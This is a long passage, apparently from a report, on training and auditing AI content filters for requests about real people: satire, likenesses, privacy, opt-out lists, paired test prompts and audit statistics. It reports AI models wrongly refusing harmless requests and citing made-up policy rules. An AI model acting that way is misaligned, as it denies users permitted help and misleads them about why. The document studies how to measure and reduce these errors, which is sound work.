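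One study's alternative was to have a language model answer narrow yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it refused, apologised or judged the user. Software weighted the results and added them to an ordinary helpfulness score. The method needed only 518 hand-labelled responses, but it also needed a capable grader. The largest grading model answered the questions correctly 94 per cent of the time, and the smallest 44 per cent.

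In a human evaluation, the model that learned from human safety grades produced no unsafe answers but fulfilled only 84.7 per cent of the allowed requests. The model trained with rule-based rewards gave safe answers 97.3 per cent of the time and fulfilled 97.0 per cent of the allowed requests. On a score that combines the two measures, the model trained with rule-based rewards got 97.1, the one trained on human grades 91.7, and a model with no safety training 95.8. By that measure, training on human grades lost more through wrongful refusals than it gained in safety. The policy covered erotica, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, but had no category for real people.

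The same method would work for satire. The grader could check whether a limerick ridicules the person the user named, and whether it contains a false claim that a reader might believe. Asking these narrow questions leaves less room for the grader's taste than asking whether the limerick is appropriate.

OpenAI later stopped treating the choice as one between answering and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies two grades, each between 0 and 1:

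reward = helpfulness × safety

A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can still get some reward if it gives a reason and offers a useful alternative. In an example with invented scores, a user asks for the fake photograph of Senator Whitlock's arrest. The forgery might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, and a refusal that offers an obvious cartoon instead might get a reward of 0.6. When the user asks for the limerick, a good limerick gets a reward of 1 and a bare refusal still gets only 0.1, so refusing everything is a poor strategy.

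The formula can still encourage overly cautious answers. If the grader wrongly rejects half of all satirical limericks as abusive, a good one scores 0.5 on average. A bland poem about politicians in general might also score 0.5, since it is completely safe and partly helpful. If the grader is any stricter, the model will learn to write the bland poem. Counting refusals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the bland poem looks like an answer.

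Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one trained to refuse and one trained with the new reward. Human reviewers who saw answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour rated 90 per cent of the new model's answers safe, against 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. A larger automated test, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, included requests for other people's private data, which are relevant to the example of the nurse's home address. Neither test had a category for satire or likenesses.

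### Sharing only what the setting allows

Private data needs its own rule because sharing the same fact can be appropriate in one conversation and harmful in another. Under the theory of contextual integrity, information should flow only as the norms of its setting allow. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Dana Whitlock, the nurse, may tell her doctor about an illness, but the doctor may not tell Dana's landlord.

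Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on this idea. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation, gives the details. GPT-4 wrote about 730 scenarios in which an assistant does a task for someone and has access to both necessary and inappropriate information. The model gets a penalty if it ignores the required format. Otherwise its reward is

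(required items shared ÷ all required items) − (restricted items shared ÷ all restricted items)

Suppose the assistant is writing to a hospital about the nurse's job application. It should include her qualifications and experience, but not her debts or medical history. It gets 1 − 1 = 0 if it includes everything and 0 − 0 = 0 if it includes nothing. To earn the full point, it must include all the relevant items and leave out the private ones that don't belong in the application.

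After training, the small model Qwen2.5-7B included everything required and nothing restricted in 48.4 per cent of test cases, up from 29.7 per cent. On PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark that checks what assistants disclose, the share of its helpful answers that leaked sensitive information fell from 52.4 to 33.9 per cent. That is progress, but leaks in about a third of helpful answers are still far too many. The software found required and restricted items by matching keywords, so it would miss a restricted fact worded differently. Neither test covered requests about public figures.

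*PrivacyAlign* (2026) replaces the keywords with human judgment. Its dataset has 3,516 annotations by 599 people on 1,350 cases, and a grading model receives those annotations when it scores new answers to the same prompts. According to *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems with several users, the annotators marked omissions as well as leaks, so an assistant can't get a good grade by withholding everything.

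Telling a model to be careful is a poor substitute for this training. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes research in which GPT-5's privacy violations rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent after forty, and to 25.1 per cent when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. Models told to protect privacy shared either everything or nothing.

### Pairs on either side of the boundary

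Like a classifier, a model that sees Senator Whitlock's name only in forbidden examples can score perfectly by refusing whenever the name appears. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studies this kind of error, in which wording from harmful training examples later causes refusals of harmless requests. Adding harmless examples helps, but their subject matters. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, yet most of the harmless ones were ordinary tasks, such as describing the mood of a poem. A model can learn to do these tasks and still not learn which requests about a senator are harmless.

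The most relevant experiment put harmful and harmless requests about the same political subject side by side. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues at the company Multiverse Computing tried to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse political manipulation while still answering factual questions. Training it only on refusals raised its refusal rate from 9 to 85 per cent on manipulative prompts, but also from 2 to 74 per cent on the harmless XSTest questions.

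The researchers then had a model write pairs of requests, each pair about a single subject. In one pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in Scott Morrison's 2020 refugee policy, and the other asks for an argument that the agency's enforcement of the policy was malicious. The researchers added about 5,000 harmless requests of this type to the training data and tested the trained model on 1,539 new pairs.

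| Share of test requests | Without the harmless counterparts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful requests refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |

The training removed most of the wrongful refusals, but the model also answered somewhat more requests that it should have refused. A second model trained with a similar set of harmless requests also improved, but still refused 29 per cent of the harmless test requests. Some of the prompts name real politicians, but the study didn't report separate results for them. Of nearly 12,000 further training prompts that only sound dangerous, 75 asked about the public record of a named person and 89 used satire or journalistic hyperbole.

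The "harmful" argument about the Border Force is also ordinary political criticism. Under a policy that allows satire of office-holders, refusing to write it would be overblocking, much like refusing to write a protest flyer. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that whoever deploys the model chooses the boundary. The training moves a model towards whatever boundary the examples contain, so a developer can use it to teach a bad boundary as easily as a good one.

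### Grading both halves together

Two kinds of paired requests about real people would be useful in training. The first kind keeps the name and changes the purpose, as with the limerick about Senator Whitlock and the fake photograph of her arrest. A model could handle that pair correctly just by learning that poems are fine and pictures aren't. A better pair would be two requests for pictures of the arrest, one for an obvious newspaper cartoon and the other for a photograph that the user will post as real.

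The second kind keeps the purpose of the request but changes the person. A user asks for a limerick about Senator Whitlock's endless speeches, and then for one on the same topic about Senator Tom Bexley, an invented member of the other party. Both requests are allowed, so the model should write both limericks. Rewarding the model only for treating the senators alike isn't enough, because it could do that by refusing both requests.

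If each request counts separately, a model that always refuses gets half marks on pairs with one allowed and one forbidden request. It never gets a complete pair, so a developer who gives credit only for complete pairs removes the reward for blanket refusal. Guessing doesn't help much either. A model that refuses at random with probability *r* still gets half the requests right on average, but it completes only

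*r* × (1 − *r*)

of the pairs, which is never more than a quarter.

The table adds a third pair, two requests for a sexual image, one of each senator, both of which the model should refuse.

| Way of answering | Requests right, out of 6 | Complete pairs, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 3 | 1 |
| Fulfil everything | 3 | 1 |
| Refuse whenever "Dana Whitlock" appears | 3 | 0 |
| Follow the written rule | 6 | 3 |

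All three crude strategies get half the requests right. Blanket refusal gets both requests for sexual images right, and blanket compliance gets both requests for limericks right, so most training pairs should have one allowed and one forbidden request.

López-Ávila and colleagues reported results for harmless and harmful requests separately, but their figures give a range for the share of pairs in which the model handled both requests correctly. Without the harmless counterparts, the model handled 67.06 per cent of the harmless requests and 91.88 per cent of the harmful ones correctly, so it got both right in at least 59 per cent of pairs (the two figures added together, minus 100) and at most 67 per cent. With the counterparts, the range is 84 to 88 per cent, an improvement of at least 16 points.

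Pair grades work only if the model sometimes gets the difficult half of the pair right. The algorithm that Lan and colleagues used compares several answers to one prompt and learns from the differences between their grades. If the model refuses to write the limerick every time, every attempt gets the same grade and the model learns nothing. The developer should therefore first train it on examples of good limericks.

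### Biased graders and famous names

Mu and colleagues found that graders given vague instructions fall back on personal biases. For example, some of their graders preferred answers that gave an American suicide hotline, which is useless to someone in another country. Political bias could affect grading in the same way. If graders marked 30 per cent of limericks about Senator Whitlock as abusive, but only 10 per cent of equally rude ones about Senator Bexley, the model would be rewarded less for mocking Whitlock and would learn to treat her more gently.

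Before training, a developer can test graders for political bias by giving them the same limerick with the names swapped. If the scores differ widely, the developer could recruit graders with different politics or hide the name and party wherever graders don't need them to check a fact. An AI grader needs the same test, because it may have learned a bias from its own training.

The swaps should cover more than political party. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 older open-weight models to take on various identities and do harmless classification tasks. The models refused about 15 per cent of the time when playing a Black person and 4 per cent when playing an able-bodied person. The model and task affected refusals more than the identity did, and the effect of identity was smaller in more capable models.

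Famous people cause another problem because training text contains much more about them. In *Learning to Refuse*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested how much Llama 3 had learned about 2,492 people with Wikipedia pages. The pages of those it had learned most about had averaged about 69,000 views a month, against 37,000 for the rest. If a developer also draws its examples from the news, a few presidents will dominate them, and the model may learn how to treat those presidents instead of the rule. Using many invented politicians and reusing each request with different names would help.

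A person's fame can also change after training ends, as the nurse's would if she began her staffing campaign. OpenAI notes that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction. The conversation or search results in each training example should therefore state the person's role. That role should vary between examples, so that the model has to read it instead of recalling it. For instance, the same invented woman could be a private nurse in one example and a campaigner in the next.

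Refusals that cite a false rule, such as Claude's refusal to criticise Erdogan, need a separate grade. Safe-completion training rewards clear explanations, so a confident false explanation could score as well as a true one unless the grader checks it. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals by the reason given, such as inability, company policy or ethics. Their AI grader agreed with the human labels on 72 of 77 refusals. A developer could use a similar grader to find refusals that cite a policy, then check each claim against the written policy and give no reward for invented rules.

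### Consulting an opt-out list

A developer shouldn't train the names on an opt-out list into the model, because even perfect training would go out of date as soon as somebody joined or left the list. Liu and colleagues tried something close to this by teaching Llama 3 to refuse questions about a chosen group of real people. One setting cut the model's correct answers about those people by 94 per cent, but it also cut accuracy about everyone else to 68 per cent of what it had been. Another setting better balanced refusing questions about the group with answering accurately about everyone else.

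The system can instead look up the person when a request arrives and show the model the current entry. For Senator Whitlock, the entry might record that she holds public office, that the company has verified her identity, and that she objects to realistic images and advertisements but not to caricature. The model would weigh this along with the purpose and style of the picture. It would still draw the snail caricature, but it would decline a request for a realistic picture of her opening a library and perhaps offer a drawing instead.

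Matched pairs can teach this too. Each pair keeps the request the same and changes only the entry. The model should make the library picture if the entry contains no objection and decline if it contains one, but it should draw the snail in both cases. If every example used new invented names, the model would have to read the entry because memorising names wouldn't help.

*Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi et al., 2025) offers some support for supplying missing facts in this way. Models made better privacy decisions when the researchers systematically clarified ambiguous details. Precision rose by up to 13.3 per cent and recall (the share of relevant cases the models caught) by up to 22.3 per cent. The study covered AI agents' privacy decisions in general, and an opt-out entry is a simpler fact than many of the details involved in those decisions.

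The lookup still has to find the right Dana Whitlock, and a model can't correct a mistaken entry it has no reason to doubt. Users may also paste in a fake entry that lists the senator as having consented. OpenAI's models already learn to give instructions from the company more authority than instructions from users. Similarly, the model should believe an opt-out entry only if it comes from the company's own software.

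### Rules outside the model's judgment

Fixed rules, such as the one against realistic sexual images of real people, need training examples too. A developer can write several requests for a realistic sexual image of Senator Whitlock, with one user saying it is a joke, another saying it is for research, and a third claiming to be the senator. A response that produces the image should get a safety grade of zero in every case, which makes the whole reward zero under OpenAI's formula. The same approach applies to the other fixed rules, which cover sexual images of children, private home addresses and admitted forgeries.

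Training alone can't guarantee these refusals. Even after the training with pairs, the model that López-Ávila and colleagues tested failed to refuse about 12 per cent of the requests it should have refused. That may be tolerable for one-sided political arguments, but not for sexual images of real people, so the company still needs a separate check on the output to enforce the fixed rules. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes both a privacy checker of this type and the training by Lan and colleagues, and a company can use the two together. The checker's developers don't have to account for satire, so they can concentrate on recognising a few kinds of output reliably.

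## How filters and models could be audited

An outsider with an account and a set of test requests can measure a system's overblocking and underblocking rates. An auditor needs the company's records to find out why a name is on a list or how many ordinary users a block affects. The outside audit is easier to start because researchers have been building tests for it since 2023.

### XSTest and its successors

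*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten ways in which a harmless request can resemble a harmful one. Two groups concern privacy. One covers public facts about well-known people and institutions, such as Queen Elizabeth II's date of birth, and the other covers private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. The test also includes 200 unsafe questions, made by changing as few words of the safe ones as possible, so that a model can't do well overall by answering everything.

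GPT-4 refused few of the safe questions overall, but fully refused 52 per cent of those about fictional characters and 8 per cent of those about public people and institutions. Meta's Llama 2 refused to say where Rishi Sunak's office was while he was Britain's prime minister. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to an overemphasis on what the question asked for rather than whom it was about.

Anyone can rerun the test with the three commands listed in Inspect Evals' *XSTest*, but it is too easy for current models. In August 2026, Jordan sent six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found that they now rarely fail the classic tests of unnecessary refusal (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). Even for earlier models, a good score was weak evidence because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, their test can reveal a weakness but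 can't show that a model will handle other requests well.

Newer tests are much larger because language models write the prompts. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to requests for pictures, with 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful counterparts. One of its nine categories is the privacy of individuals, but the prompts contain no personally identifiable information, so they presumably don't name real people. *OVERT* also keeps only prompts that another model often refused, so its refusal rates are higher than they would be for ordinary requests.

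Two other tests do cover real people, but each can detect only one kind of error. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. All of these requests are harmless, so the test can detect only overblocking. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) has models watch videos of celebrities and then asks for the celebrities' phone numbers, addresses and emails, which the models should always refuse to give. A model could get full marks by refusing every request for contact details, even one for the phone number of the Toronto mayor's office.

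None of these tests focuses on satire of a named person or on two people who share a name, so an auditor would have to write those requests.

### Running an audit from outside

The auditor first has to decide which requests the system should refuse. The company's published policy is the fairest standard, and two people should apply it separately before they see any of the system's answers. The auditor should put requests on which they disagree in a separate group, because it would hardly be fair to fault the system where two careful readers disagree. The test set needs many allowed and many forbidden requests, as in the Chinese standard's two question banks.

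The audit needs to use real people, because an invented name won't be on any company's blocklist. It should include office-holders, people known for a single event, private people and namesakes. For private people, the auditor can recruit volunteers who agree to let strangers ask an AI system for their addresses or have it edit their photographs.

An auditor can test for unequal treatment by changing only the name in a request. Greene and colleagues did this with some of their headlines, turning a story about Kamala Harris holding a rally in Wisconsin into one about Tim Walz. But changing any word can change an answer, so a name swap needs a comparison. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), a study of search software, also swaps an adjective ("dedicated" for "committed") or a university and keeps the name. If those edits alter as many results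 as a new name does, the name probably isn't the cause.

Identical requests can get different answers too. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients, measures this random variation before attributing any difference to a swap. A model that refuses one request in ten at random will treat 18 per cent of identical pairs differently. The direction of the differences is more informative than their number. An auditor might ask for limericks about two senators on 200 topics and find that the model refuses only the first senator's on 15 topics and only the second's on 5. Among 20 differences, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 4 per cent of the time.

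Each request should also be tested in several wordings. Some should keep the name and the meaning, and a person should check these because a language model can easily soften an accusation when it paraphrases. Others should replace the name with a description, to show whether a system blocks "Daniel Craig" but allows requests that describe him without naming him.

The auditor then repeats the whole set every week or month to catch sudden changes like Stability AI's in 2024. A fixed set of prompts becomes outdated as the news changes, so Greene and colleagues suggest a rolling sample of headlines that drops the oldest. An auditor could keep half the requests fixed, to compare months, and renew the other half. The auditor should also record the exact model version where the company offers one. Only one of the nine models in Jordan's main experiment had a version fixed by date, so repeating the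 test on the other eight would measure whatever the companies were running that day.

Finally, the auditor should send the same requests through the app and the API. Cheng and colleagues did this with OpenAI's DALL·E 3, with striking results for individual privacy.

| Route to DALL·E 3 | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful counterparts refused |
|---|---|---|
| API | 7.5% | 55% |
| ChatGPT website | 88% | 93% |

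The website refused nearly every prompt in this category, harmful or harmless, while the API distinguished between the two. Across all nine categories, the API refused 18.5 per cent of the harmless prompts and the website refused 51.7 per cent. The researchers tested the website by hand on a smaller sample, but sampling error can't explain a gap that wide. They suspect that OpenAI set stricter filters for the general public. A company that published only the API figures would understate how often most people have harmless prompts refused.

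An outsider can sometimes guess which part of the system refused a request. Noels and colleagues sorted refusals into error messages, canned replies that recur word for word, and replies that the model composed. They took the first two kinds as signs of a separate filter. Error messages are good evidence of a filter, but repeated wording is much weaker evidence because a trained model can also repeat itself. Nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals on XSTest read "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", and Llama 4 Maverick often gave the Oversight Board a similar one-line reply with the cloud filters off.

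### How many requests are enough

The Oversight Board's models refused 14 per cent of requests to criticise the powerful in permissive places and 34 per cent in restrictive ones. An auditor who wants to detect a gap of that size needs this many requests in each group:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so an audit of a system with no real gap would raise a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the audit would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. With rates of 0.14 and 0.34, *n* is about 71.

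Those 71 requests have to be independent, and repeats of one request are not. The Oversight Board put 40 different requests for criticism to each model in each group of countries and repeated each one five times, which makes 200 answers. If a model always gave the same answer to the same request, the 200 answers would contain no more information than 40. In general,

effective number of answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

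where *m* is the number of repeats and *ρ* measures how closely repeats agree, from 0 to 1. With five repeats and a *ρ* of 0.8, 200 answers are worth about 48. Jordan likewise found that precision came from the number of different requests and hardly at all from repeating them. Repeats are still useful for measuring how erratic a model is, but two or three of each will usually do.

Different requests about the same leader aren't independent either. Llama refused every flyer about Xi Jinping, so it would probably have refused another 66 about him, which would have added no information about how it treats other leaders. An auditor has to test many leaders to generalize about them.

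Forbidden requests raise a different problem, because a good system fails so rarely that an audit may find no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is still about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 random trials can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 of them. For sexual images of real people, a 1 per cent failure rate would be terrible, and a small audit can't exclude it. The limit also applies only to requests like those tested, so 300 blunt requests reveal little about how often the system fails when users keep rewording theirs.

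XSTest is small by this standard. Llama 2 fully refused 3 of XSTest's 25 questions about public people and institutions, or 12 per cent, but the true rate for similar questions could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

### When the grader is wrong

Auditors usually have software identify refusals to avoid reading thousands of answers. The measured refusal rate depends on how refusal is defined. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology questions, reports a rate of 30.2 per cent under a strict definition and 47.3 per cent for the same answers if partial compliance also counts as refusal. *Self-CTRL* (2026) treats partial refusals as compliance, while *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both direct and indirect refusals. An auditor has to state the definition in advance and, for satire, could follow the Oversight Board in counting a poem that mocks nobody as a refusal.

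Software also makes mistakes when applying the rule. Röttger and colleagues compared their own reading of the answers with two automatic methods. One looked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" at the start of an answer, and the other used GPT-4 to judge the answer.

| Safe questions refused, fully or partly | People's reading | Stock phrases | GPT-4 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original instructions | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
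| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% |

The phrase search missed many of Llama's refusals but found too many in GPT-4's answers. It counted a helpful reply about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began by saying sorry about the hamster. All three methods ranked the five systems tested in the same order, so a crude grader may be good enough to rank models even when its percentages are wrong.

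Shared names can also cause grading errors. When Noels and colleagues asked about Michael Collins, Gemini's response identified two prominent people with that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. The grading model marked this as a refusal. An auditor who used that grader would penalise a system for checking which person the user meant.

The distortion follows a simple formula:

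measured rate = true rate × share of refusals caught + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose the true refusal rates are 14 and 34 per cent, and the grader catches 80 per cent of refusals but also flags 20 per cent of ordinary answers as refusals. The measured rates will be about 28 and 40 per cent. Both are too high, and the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 245 requests per group instead of 71.

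The Oversight Board's grader was far more accurate. On 390 answers that people had also labelled, it caught 201 of 206 refusals and wrongly marked 5 of the 184 other answers as refusals. Using the formula in reverse to correct for these errors changes the Board's refusal rates from 14 and 34 per cent to roughly 12 and 33, a difference too small to matter. The correction assumes the grader errs equally often in both groups. If it missed more refusals about one party's politicians than about the other's, its errors could create an apparent gap where none exists or hide a real one, so people should check a sample from each group.

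Graders should also judge responses by what the model delivered. Li and colleagues found that responses sometimes include a refusal but still provide what the user asked for, or agree to the request without fulfilling it. Images are even harder to grade. Sony AI's celebrity detector, for example, was unreliable.

### What a list should record

An outside audit might reveal that a chatbot stops at the name David Mayer, but not which David Mayer the company meant. Only the company can provide that information, if someone recorded it. The table shows what a useful entry might contain, again using Senator Whitlock as the example.

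| Record | Example | Problem it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Person meant | Dana Whitlock, senator, with a link to her official page | Treating the nurse as the senator |
| Who asked | Her lawyer, whose authority the company checked | Requests from impostors |
| Reason | The chatbot invented a bribery conviction; copy attached | Blocks that nobody can explain later |
| Where it applies | Questions answered from memory, in the app and the API | Spoiling class lists, or leaving one route open |
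| Expiry | Ends after six months unless a new test still finds the false claim | Blocks that outlive their cause |
| Appeals | Three received, two upheld, average wait four days | Namesakes with nowhere to complain |

The entry should also record which employee approved the block and whether the person affected asked for it. Jonathan Zittrain, for example, did not ask for the block on his name.

An appeal has to start with a message explaining to the user what happened. "A rule about a name in your request stopped this answer" would be enough, with a link for people who think the rule was applied to the wrong person. The nurse shouldn't have to send in her passport to get help with a cover letter, because a reviewer can see from the request that it isn't about the senator. The remedy is to narrow the entry so that it no longer blocks cover letters. Exempting only her account would leave every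 other Dana Whitlock blocked, along with anyone who writes to them.

The auditor should also run test requests with the filter on and off, which an outsider usually can't do. Noels and colleagues tried a similar comparison with Gemini and saw many more error messages under Google's default settings, but they had to use two different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not account for the whole difference. The company could run one version both ways and see which answers each filter entry changes.

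### Reading what the system blocked

Auditors have to read a random sample of the requests a block stopped to learn what it does, because records describe only its purpose. If 90 out of 100 requests blocked for "David Mayer" were class lists, invoices and email signatures, the block would need narrowing, whatever its original purpose.

Auditors need data on both blocked and fulfilled requests to calculate the error rates. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, reading all 278 refusals would reveal the 198 mistakes, but the overblocking rate also depends on how many allowed requests the system fulfilled. Underblocking is harder to find, because a random sample of 278 fulfilled requests would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 20 forbidden ones that got through. Reviewers could read more of the requests that a classifier scored as borderline, then weight the results to correct for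 the uneven sampling.

### What companies disclose now

Companies publish much less than this. OpenAI published a count of refused election images but no estimate of how many refusals were mistakes. It also wouldn't discuss individual name blocks with Zittrain, except the block on his own name. Hoag and colleagues note that only one of the five safety measures in OpenAI's DALL·E 3 system card specifically mentions intellectual property, a category in which they include celebrity likenesses.

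Search engines offer a better precedent. Since a European court ruling in 2014, people have been able to ask Google to remove results from searches for their names. *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe* (2025) reports that by August 2017 Google had received over 588,000 requests, covering more than 2.1 million web addresses, and that between fifty and a hundred people worked on them full time. Google published totals and anonymised examples. *Freedom of expression and 'right to be forgotten' cases in the Netherlands* (2025) describes one of these examples, in which Google refused a man's request to remove more than 50 links to reports of public outcry over accusations that he had abused welfare services.

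An example like that lets readers argue about where the line should be without learning whom it concerns. But the totals didn't show whether the requests came mainly from ordinary citizens, politicians or criminals. An AI company could report how many entries on its blocklist concern office-holders, other public figures and private people.

The Oversight Board is most concerned about governments. It wants AI companies to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training to everyday use, and to publish a policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law. It wants notices to users to cover laws, company policies, formal government requests and informal pressure, and to identify the country and the restriction. The Board also wants companies to give standardised documents about these risks to the businesses and governments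 that build on their models.

Meta, Google and X already publish information about government requests, and in 2024 Meta carried out the Board's recommendation to tell users when it removes a post because a government asked. These disclosures could also cover name lists if each entry recorded whether an official had requested it. A request from Senator Whitlock's official staff to block her name should count as a government request, even if the letter describes it as a privacy matter.

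A notice can accurately explain why an answer was blocked only if the company knows the cause. When a filter stops an answer, the software can report which rule it applied. A model that has learned to avoid discussing the king of Thailand has no rule to report, and it may invent one if it writes its own notice. Notices should therefore come from the filter's records, never from the model's explanation of its own behavior. The Board asks companies to look for learned patterns of avoidance, report them and fix them, which requires the kind of testing an outside auditor does.

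### Exposed names and private conversations

Publishing a filter's full list of blocked names would hurt some of the people on it. Many may be there because a chatbot falsely accused them of a crime or because strangers made sexual images of them, and curious readers would go looking for the story. Anyone who wanted to get around the filter would also learn which names to misspell.

A company can avoid most of this by publishing totals and showing the full list only to an auditor who is bound to secrecy. The totals would show how many entries there were by reason and type of person, the average age of the entries, how many had expired and how many appeals had succeeded. The company would need to be careful with very small groups, because a line reading "regulators: 1" would identify Guido Scorza to anyone who followed the story. Requests from serving politicians to suppress lawful criticism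 deserve less secrecy, since voters have an interest in knowing who made them.

ChatGPT's users had already discovered that some names were blocked, so a notice that a name rule had stopped the answer would have told them little more. The notice should leave out the reason for the rule, which could reveal a private complaint.

The privacy objection to auditing logs is harder to answer. A blocked request may contain a medical history, a home address or a draft resignation letter, and the person who typed it didn't expect an auditor to read it. Software can first replace names and addresses with labels, so that a reviewer reads "Person A, a nurse, applying to a children's ward". That is usually enough to tell whether the request is about a senator or someone with the same name. But the software will miss some names, particularly unusual ones, and a detailed story can identify someone even without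 a name.

A company can reduce the exposure by keeping blocked requests for only a few weeks, drawing a small sample and letting users opt out of review. Each step makes the audit a little worse. For example, people with sensitive requests are the most likely to opt out, and the filter may also treat them worst. The company can do much of the audit without private conversations by running test requests written by outsiders through its live filters. It would still need some real conversations, because someone designing a test in 2024 would probably not have thought to include a teacher's class list with the name David Mayer on it.
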